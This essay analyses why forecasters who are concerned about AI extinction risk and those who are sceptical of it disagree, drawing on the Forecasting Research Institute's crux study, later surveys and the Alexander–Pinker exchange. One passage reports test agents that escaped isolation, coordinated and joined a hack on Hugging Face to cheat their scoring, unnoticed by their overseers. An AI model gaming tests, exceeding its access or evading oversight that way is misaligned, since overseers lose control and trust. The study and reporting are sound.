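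The exchange of evidence explained little of even this small change in estimates. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were reacting to how seriously governments and the public were now taking AI. One had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Only one mentioned the kind of fact an exchange of evidence should supply, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

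The gap remained wide when the question included catastrophes that left some survivors. When the Institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two sides' median estimates were 32% and 1%.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters beyond AI.

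Poor engagement looks unlikely after so many hours. The Institute tested understanding at the end by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants accurately reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many separate things to go wrong, and that they distrusted arguments with little evidence. The sceptics listed fast progress, the unsolved problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and the commercial pressure to be careless. One sceptic even wrote in the voice of the concerned and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

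The one mismatch was that sceptics were much more likely than the concerned to list "an extreme danger deserves caution even if it is improbable" as a leading argument for concern. That argument justifies taking precautions, but not believing that catastrophe has a 20% chance. Some sceptics may therefore have mistaken an argument about how likely catastrophe is for one about how cautious to be.

Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood. A person can also list an opponent's arguments without grasping why others find them convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach. They describe their evidence against this explanation as moderate, which seems about right.

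### How to measure a crux

Two people who understand each other perfectly may still expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer. Participants and staff suggested about 250 of these events, called cruxes. The Institute turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person's answers implied catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

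They scored each question by its value of information, which they define as "how much knowing the answer to a question would change an individual's belief". They average this change over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. An event that would greatly change someone's view therefore scores low if that person thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

In their example, a concerned person puts catastrophe at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance and says that her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened. Her estimate must then rise to 29.7% if it does not happen, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one:

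0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If she expected her estimate to end up lower on average, she should lower it now. There is a 20% chance that it will move by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it will move by 4.7, so the average size of the move is about 7.5 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published values fit a standard formula from information theory. The uncertainty in a probability p is

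H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and the value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. With logarithms to base 10, the concerned person's uncertainty is 0.244 now, 0.101 if the event happens and 0.264 if it does not. (It rises in the last case because 29.7% is nearer to an even chance than 25% is.) The value of information is therefore

0.244 − (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264) ≈ 0.013

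An oracle who told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all her uncertainty, so the most she could learn is 0.244. The crux gives her about 5% of that. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this example because it roughly matches the best question for the median concerned participant. For the median sceptic, the best question gave almost 10% of what an oracle would. This is like someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and would raise it to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and lower it to 0.41% if it did not.

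Many questions scored zero because their answers would not have changed people's estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the project's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least a hundred people, but her estimate of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the attack happened. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. Some of these were on popular topics in the public debate, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. A few questions may have scored zero because they were poorly worded. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems would come to seek power and resources, but two questions on the subject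 scored zero while others scored well.

### The best shared crux

The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their views closer, so the researchers also measured each question's value of discrimination. This is how much two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement, and it is negative if they expect to disagree more.

In an ideal case, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they disagree only about whether AI will drive an enormous economic boom by 2030. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Both would put the chance of extinction at 90% if the boom came and below 1% if it did not, so they would agree almost completely once 2030 arrived.

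The best shared crux that the project found was much weaker. It asked whether METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the pair in the middle, with the aliases Blake and Yael, it worked like this:

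| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe: estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe: estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe: estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two chances of a yes into one of about 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap after the answer is then

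0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is one point less than now, or slightly under 5% of the gap. The published figure is 5.35%, because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale here too. Their result fits a formula that multiplies the difference between two probabilities by the difference between their log odds:

(a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.13 for Blake and Yael now, 1.60 after a yes and 0.92 after a no. The weighted average of the yes and no values is 1.07, about 5% below the current value.

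Blake's view would hardly change with either answer, which is the main reason the crux does so little to narrow the disagreement. A yes would push the pair further apart. They expect to converge only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried. The two sides would therefore come closer only because the concerned were gradually reassured by several years in which nothing alarming happened.

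The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance. Under the rule about averages, a person who puts catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Small expected changes therefore follow from a low estimate and are not a sign of a closed mind.

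The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that we shouldn't have expected a strong crux, because if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. This argument is convincing for questions that people could have answered by looking something up, since one of them probably would have, but less convincing for questions about the future. Alice and Bob have an almost perfect crux and still disagree by 39 points, because neither can find out in 2023 what the economy will do by 2030. The project's result shows that the concerned and the sceptics don't have a crux like that, at least among the questions the project tried.

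The 5% figure also applies to one question at a time. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so the events of this decade as a whole could bring the sides closer than any single crux would.

Some evidence would do little to settle the disagreement, because people who agree that it matters would draw opposite conclusions from it. For the concerned, one of the most informative questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They gave this a 43% chance, and the sceptics gave it 2%. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become extremely powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

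### Whose change of mind would count

The two groups' lists of best cruxes shared only one kind of question. The sceptics would learn most from whether technology able to kill everyone was on its way, whether an AI system had swung a democratic election by itself, and whether developers had been forced to disable an expensive system because it sought power. The concerned wanted to know whether major powers would go to war, what METR would find, and whether anyone would solve alignment in theory.

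These preferences make sense if each side is unsure about a different step on the path to catastrophe. Many sceptics think it would be difficult to kill everybody, so a new means of doing it would matter to them. The concerned mostly take the means for granted and worry about whether AI will have the wrong goals. Both groups gave a 5% chance that alignment would be solved by 2030. If it were, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. An argument about alignment can therefore matter a lot to the concerned and hardly at all to sceptics.

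However, each group's most informative question for 2030 was about the views of people like its own members. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

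| Share of the most that a person could learn (median) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 2.43% | 0% |

Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that his response would depend on their reasons. This question would also increase disagreement the most, because the sceptics would not react but the concerned would become slightly more worried if the researchers stayed worried, as they expected.

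Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this shows people take their views from their friends. They think participants mostly assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, those people had seen new evidence and responded to it correctly. The sceptics' answers partly support this reading. Even if the median superforecaster went to 5%, the median sceptic would go only to 1%, so the sceptics don't appear to be conforming blindly. Nine of the eleven sceptics were also superforecasters from the tournament, so the question came close to asking them to predict their own opinions, which alone could make it look informative.

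Even so, the two sides differed in whom they trusted as well as in what they believed. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates because of good new evidence, that evidence should matter to a sceptic too. A sceptic who gives their change of mind no weight must either think that they don't respond properly to evidence or have an estimate so low that good news can't reduce it much. The second explanation fits a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% quite well. The project can't separate these explanations, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish trust in peers from conformity to them.

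### The next thousand years

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, a prediction that divides many other people. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen after that. When the Institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said never.

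Sceptics gave several reasons why a wait of several centuries might follow the arrival of powerful AI. They argued that the last few per cent of tasks might include many important ones, as with self-driving cars, and that an AI system would need good robots to gain control of physical resources. Some expected people to choose not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned.

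At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction through accidental or deliberate misuse of AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
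| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Over a thousand years, the two sides nearly agree. Counting the broader set of outcomes only up to 2100 (the row for this century) cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than five, but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. That gap closes only when later centuries are included. The sceptics seem to think that AI may well go badly wrong, but later and less completely than the concerned group expects.

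This agreement is weaker than it appears. Much of the sceptics' 30% may be for outcomes that humanity would survive. On the chance that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the groups were as far apart as before, with the sceptics at 0.02% and the other group at 12%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change over such periods. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions no more than two years ahead, and many participants said their own long-range numbers were rough guesses.

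### Which claim is extraordinary

The remaining disagreements go beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned found it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on surviving next to machines much smarter than they are.

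Teshi, one of the concerned, described how this affected people's calculations. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while the concerned did the same for survival. If each list has four items at 50%, the chance of extinction is 6% by the first method and 94% by the second. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two groups disagree about what happens if nothing in particular intervenes, and that depends on a general picture of the world.

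The two groups also had different ways of predicting the future. Sceptics relied on past cases and thought that complicated changes take a long time. They pointed out that old technologies tend to persist after people predict their end, and that reality usually turns out messier than theory. The concerned thought that AI would change the world too much for past cases to help, and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. They knew, though, that many people had wrongly predicted upheavals from new technologies, and the sceptics knew that no past case is a perfect match.

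This account fits what participants said, but Rosenberg and colleagues supported it mainly by quoting them and by finding the other explanations insufficient. They did not test whether these habits carry over to other debates. They also don't know why people have these habits, but suggest a mixture of knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives.

The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned group, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody measured either trait. Nine of the sceptics were experienced forecasters doing a paid forecasting task, which could explain their punctuality.

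### How far the result can be trusted

The strongest reason for caution is how the Institute chose the sceptics. All of them had gone through months of argument in the 2022 tournament and still put extinction below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded was excluded. Colleagues had recommended the concerned participants for their ability to present the case for concern, and these participants had probably heard the usual objections many times. Groups that have already resisted each other's arguments will tend to keep resisting them. The project therefore shows that more exchange does little to change the settled views of well-informed people, but not how they came to hold those views. Different evidence could have played a larger part at that stage.

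A related problem is that Open Philanthropy, the funder, helped decide who represented the concerned group by recommending or approving participants. This needn't have made the estimates more extreme, but it favoured people from the intellectual community around effective altruism. Worried people from elsewhere might have had different cruxes and trusted different authorities.

The exchange was also uneven. The sceptics received extra reading and expert sessions, all presenting the case for concern, and worked more than twice as long as the concerned group. The project is therefore a good test of whether sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't met the arguments for concern, but a poorer test of whether the concerned group has spent enough time with the case against.

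Rosenberg and colleagues remark that participants started with different priors and got little new evidence about AI's future from eight weeks of talking and reading comments. This weakens one of their own inferences. They say that if the groups disagreed only about facts concerning AI, they would change their minds on learning a new fact. But if few new facts came up, the lack of movement is weak evidence of how people would have responded to one.

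The answers about cruxes need particular care, because there were too few participants to rank most cruxes reliably and people found it hard to predict their own reactions. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with growing death tolls by 2030 would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the Institute asked for an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's original estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

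The lack of convergence is not especially unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, and scholars rarely gave up their original theory. Most participants in the AI project changed their numbers, but in different directions and for unrelated reasons, so the gap stayed almost the same.

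### An hour with newcomers

Testing people who have not yet heard the arguments would avoid selecting for those who resist them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the five alignment researchers whose change of mind would have been very informative to the concerned group in the 2023 project. He spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

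About 180 people came to the event, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after it. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed it largely unimpeded. This outcome is broader than the one in the 2023 project, and the assumption removes one of the sceptics' main reasons for optimism, that society will step in.

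The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to raise their estimates:

| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
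|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all, and the fall among experts comes from only two people.)

We would expect this pattern if arguments change people's minds mainly when people haven't heard them before. It also fits the 2023 project, where people who already knew the arguments changed their views little in eight weeks. Differences in exposure to the arguments could therefore explain part of the disagreement between newcomers and everyone else, even if they explain little of the one between Blake and Yael.

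The study can't show that the arguments caused the change. It had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was extremely worried from the start. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about unimpeded development, gave a median answer of 5%.

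The event also did not bring people's estimates closer together. Beforehand, newcomers and experts in the audience gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the less people had known, the higher their estimates tended to be. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This followed about an hour in which one side had a committed advocate and the other had only a moderator's questions. Kestin and Soares did not test whether a sceptical speaker could have lowered the same people's estimates by as much.

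## Checking both sides against what has happened since 2022

The Harvard audience heard evidence that one side had selected, but neither side selected the events of the four years since the 2022 tournament. If the concerned and the sceptics disagree about facts, these events should help. Outsiders can compare what each side predicted and give more trust to the side that did better, and people who called an event unlikely should change their minds when it happens.

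How much they should change depends on what their opponents expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. The tournament's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so the experts had considered it 3.7 times as probable (a figure called the likelihood ratio). An outsider who had trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally should now put about 79% of her trust in the experts' view and 21% in the superforecasters'.

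### The tournament's first results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by then. On four of them, AI had done better than either group expected:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
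| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The same advances in language models led to all four surprises, so the combined ratio may be little higher than the ratio for a single question. If the surprises had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to about 65, which would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

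The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Many of the other questions concerned climate technology and weapons, and both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Assuming that large changes are usually slow would have helped a forecaster on hydrogen but not on mathematics, where it would have made the forecast worse. The overall score therefore depends partly on how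 many questions of each kind the tournament included.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly. This is a reason to be careful with accuracy records in a debate about extinction, since someone who always predicts no catastrophe will score very well until one happens.

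The Institute then compared the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts with their beliefs about existential risk and found correlations close to zero. This doesn't mean that the worried and the calm are equally right about 2100. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would hide any weak link between accuracy and belief.

The AI questions also tested only one part of the dispute, which was how fast AI would improve. They didn't cover whether very capable systems would turn against people or whether people could stop them. A superforecaster who now accepts the experts' whole view of AI progress could still give a much lower probability of extinction than the experts do. The superforecasters did this in a survey after the tournament, where everyone was asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

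The scoring does weaken one popular reason for siding with the sceptics, that superforecasters have the better record. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. She adds that estimates vary so much "because we are clueless". The tournament's results fit that explanation better than they fit her preference for the low estimates.

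### A year of forecasts by the concerned

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. In a more recent survey, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents were early in their careers, and three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI better and cheaper than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

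| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

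The concerned respondents were roughly right about AI's test scores and greatly underestimated its revenue. These results are evidence against the claim that people concerned about AI habitually exaggerate what it can do. They don't show that concerned people forecast better than sceptics, because the survey had no comparable group of sceptics. Respondents who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their one clear exaggeration was in expecting the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

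### Demonstrations of danger

Sceptics in the 2023 project told Rosenberg and colleagues that real demonstrations of danger would make them more worried. Evidence of dangerous abilities has grown since then. During 2025, OpenAI raised its risk ratings for its models from low to medium for hacking and acting autonomously, and from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The high level includes giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents to the 2025 survey had given the rise to high a 30% chance. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with such work.

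The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave evidence of how AI agents behave, as well as what they can do. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it believed it had isolated from the internet and from one another. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and cheat on it. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

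Each side can fit this event into its own account. The concerned have long feared that AI systems pursuing an ordinary goal would do harmful things nobody asked for, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says the attack was partly what they had worried about. A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to get a better test result, not control of the world, and that people found out and responded. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed the attack with Mounk in the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He has argued at times that AGI may already exist, but he thinks extinction by AI is about as likely as an alien landing.

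It is hard to say who should have changed their mind, because hardly anyone wrote down beforehand how likely they thought such an attack was. A sceptic who thought AI agents would stay within their instructions has learned much more from it than one who already expected them to cause embarrassing accidents. But that sceptic can now claim to have expected the attack all along, and so can the concerned. Even two unbiased people can disagree more after the same event if they started with different assumptions.

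The 2023 cruxes avoid some of this trouble because participants forecast them in advance. None appears to have formally resolved, and most run until the end of 2030.

| Crux from the 2023 project | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar body concludes that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | METR has described agents that escaped a test and worked together, which covers only part of this |
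| Developers have to disable an expensive system because it sought power | OpenAI has withheld a new model over safety concerns, which is not the same as disabling a system because it sought power |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | Probably not, since superforecasters on a 2026 panel gave a median of 2.4% for a much broader catastrophe |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | No sign of it, and Soares, one of the five, still warns that superintelligence would kill everyone |

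The first two rows come closest to the demonstrations that sceptics asked for. A sceptic who would have raised her estimate after a clear yes should perhaps raise it slightly now, because a clear yes looks more likely than it did in 2023. The last two rows cover people's beliefs and show that people have moved little towards the other side.

### Whose estimates changed

To find out whether anyone else had moved, the Forecasting Research Institute can draw on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by the news agency, gives the medians and says that the institute asked in late spring 2026, so the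 answers came before the Hugging Face attack. The 2022 tournament had asked almost the same question:

| Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimates more likely fell because the institute asked different people than because experts became much calmer while AI improved faster than they had predicted. The tournament's experts were volunteers with unusually strong ties to effective altruism, and a panel with fewer such people would give lower estimates even if nobody had changed their mind. Experts also differ widely from one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the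 experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The superforecasters' estimates for 2100 barely changed, but their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although only four years remained instead of eight. If the two groups of superforecasters are comparable, they now expect a catastrophe to come sooner if it comes, without thinking it much more likely this century. (The estimates for 2030 are so small that the tenfold rise is only 0.09 percentage points.)

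Timing and risk are easy to confuse because news of faster progress sounds like news of greater danger. When the institute asked the panel to assume rapid AI progress, optimists and pessimists alike roughly doubled their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which gives a rough measure of how timing and risk are connected. Doubling would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 2.4% to about 5%, still well below the estimates of most of the concerned.

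A larger survey does show concern rising as timelines shorten. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rose from 5% to 10%.

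The doubling probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers differ. In the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 figure of between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The respondents also changed. For the new survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less.

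The timelines in this survey also depend heavily on wording. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2042 to 2098, and the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large.

The survey doesn't show how researchers reacted to recent events either, because they answered it in December 2024. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) guesses that the figures would be higher today. This is plausible, and some well-known people have become more worried. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). But he was already concerned, and public statements come mostly from people who have become more alarmed,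 since someone whose estimate stayed at 0.1% has nothing new to announce.

Two other results from 2026 show smaller shifts than they seem to. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its results don't contradict the panel's 0.3%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person can support a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or because of job losses, so this result is weak evidence of how likely the researchers think extinction is.

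### Alexander and Pinker

Surveys seldom show why a particular person did or didn't change their mind. A public exchange in autumn 2026 gives more detail. Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. On 20 September Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates reward clever put-downs and that any bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on persuading an audience.

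Pinker's letter included a general argument against superintelligence. He thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it must learn much of what it needs to know about the world by observation and experiment.

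Alexander answered by citing Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023, when AI systems still failed to infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker doubted the technology would improve exponentially. Later models did sums like the trophy problem easily, and Alexander says an unreleased OpenAI model has recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He concludes that people should expect each generation of models to be better than the last until someone gives a good reason for progress to stop just below human level.

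Alexander also defends the idea of general intelligence. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a given test. He argues that "intelligence" may be vague in borderline cases, but so is "big", and a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

Alexander clearly has the better record on the speed of progress, but this does less damage to the rest of Pinker's case. High scores on many tests don't show that a system could learn how to defeat humanity without years of experiments, which people might notice. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's predictions to quote, and his own side's forecasts need checking too. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long reply from November, Pinker (2026) points out that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the most likely year, then six weeks away. But that forecast has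 not yet failed. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so 2027 presumably refers to an earlier stage of the story, and its authors' median dates were later still.

Pinker admitted in his first letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to a Chinese report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering under independent oversight. But he still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", because he thinks they confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

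If Pinker's low estimate had depended on AI staying weak, he should have raised it when AI became strong. But he has other reasons, at least one of which predates the events of 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him objecting to "a chain of abstract reasoning" that adds one doubtful assumption to another. Better models don't refute that objection. They may support one of the assumptions, that AI will become very capable, but someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning will still doubt the others.

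Alexander's published estimates haven't risen with AI's abilities either. He gave one in three in 2023 and one in five in June 2026. He may have good reasons for the change, such as progress in safety research, but it shows that his estimate, like Pinker's, doesn't simply follow AI's abilities. The two men now agree more about those abilities than they did in 2022, but they remain almost as far apart on extinction.

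### From the next few years to 2100

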